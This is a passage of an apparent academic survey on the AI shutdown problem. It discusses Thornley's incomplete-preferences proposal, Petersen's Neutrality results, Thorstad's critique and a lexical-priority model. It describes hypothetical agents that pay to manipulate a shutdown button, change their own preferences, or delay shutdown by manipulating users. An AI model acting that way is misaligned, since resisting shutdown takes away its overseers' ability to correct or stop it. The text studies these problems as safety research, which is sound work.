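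But an agent with no reason to close a gap may also have no reason to keep it. Thornley himself called this a serious limitation in his earlier work on the proposal. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist a change that would reverse the preference, since it would then choose y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist coming to prefer x, because choosing x is already acceptable to it.

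DSM does not remove this difficulty. If it permits the agent to end with x or y, it also permits the agent to begin by making itself prefer x to y, provided that the agent gives up nothing by doing so and the change affects no other choice. An agent that picks randomly among its permissible plans and often gets the chance to change its preferences in this way will probably do so eventually.

Thornley considered two remedies. The first drew on Tim L. Williamson's argument that an agent would often want to keep the gaps in its preferences, because a new preference would lead it to make other choices that look bad by its present preferences. Thornley was not convinced by a short version of this argument. The second remedy was to train the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but he did not want to rely on that.

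His 2025 paper also gives the gaps a smaller role once people start using the agent. He argues that a competent agent never completely rules out any shutdown time, whatever it does, so it never has to choose between options with different, certain shutdown times. All its options are lotteries that give some probability to each time, and he expects its preferences among these to be complete. The gaps between certain outcomes still matter because they help determine how it ranks the lotteries.

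If he is right, the deployed agent would never face the choices between guaranteed outcomes that Petersen's propositions protect, or the forced moves between those outcomes that the commenters attacked. The dispute would then be about lotteries, where the coin example is a harder case for him than any decision tree without chance.

Thornley reports that Petersen, in unpublished work, derives Neutrality from a condition called Comparability Class Dominance. Roughly, the condition requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if it likes the first at least as much within every comparability class and strictly more within at least one. If the agent applies this condition to the whole plan in the coin example, the condition also favours the plan that pays to manipulate the button.

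Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises Thornley's programme for sacrificing too much performance. He discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins on a small grid without tending to lengthen or shorten their runs. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but an agent that is neutral about run length randomises between short and long runs, however many coins the long run offers. Its potential loss therefore has no upper limit.

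Petersen's theorems do not rule out this kind of loss, because the neutral agent does not prefer the long run with more coins to the short one with fewer. It is a loss for the people who wanted the coins. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness, which compares each run only with the best run of the same length, differs from the total number of coins.

Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem is hard enough to justify such a drawback. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather keep what it finds in the street but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an artificial agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous.

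*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops a related idea formally. In its model, the value of shutting down depends on the instruction the agent receives, and obeying that instruction takes lexical priority over the agent's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can make up for evading a shutdown. Such an agent would comply without a gap between pressed and unpressed outcomes, but it would have to recognise what counts as evasion. Thornley thinks this is hard to train because it depends on complex human preferences. For example, delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but delaying it by satisfying the user does not.
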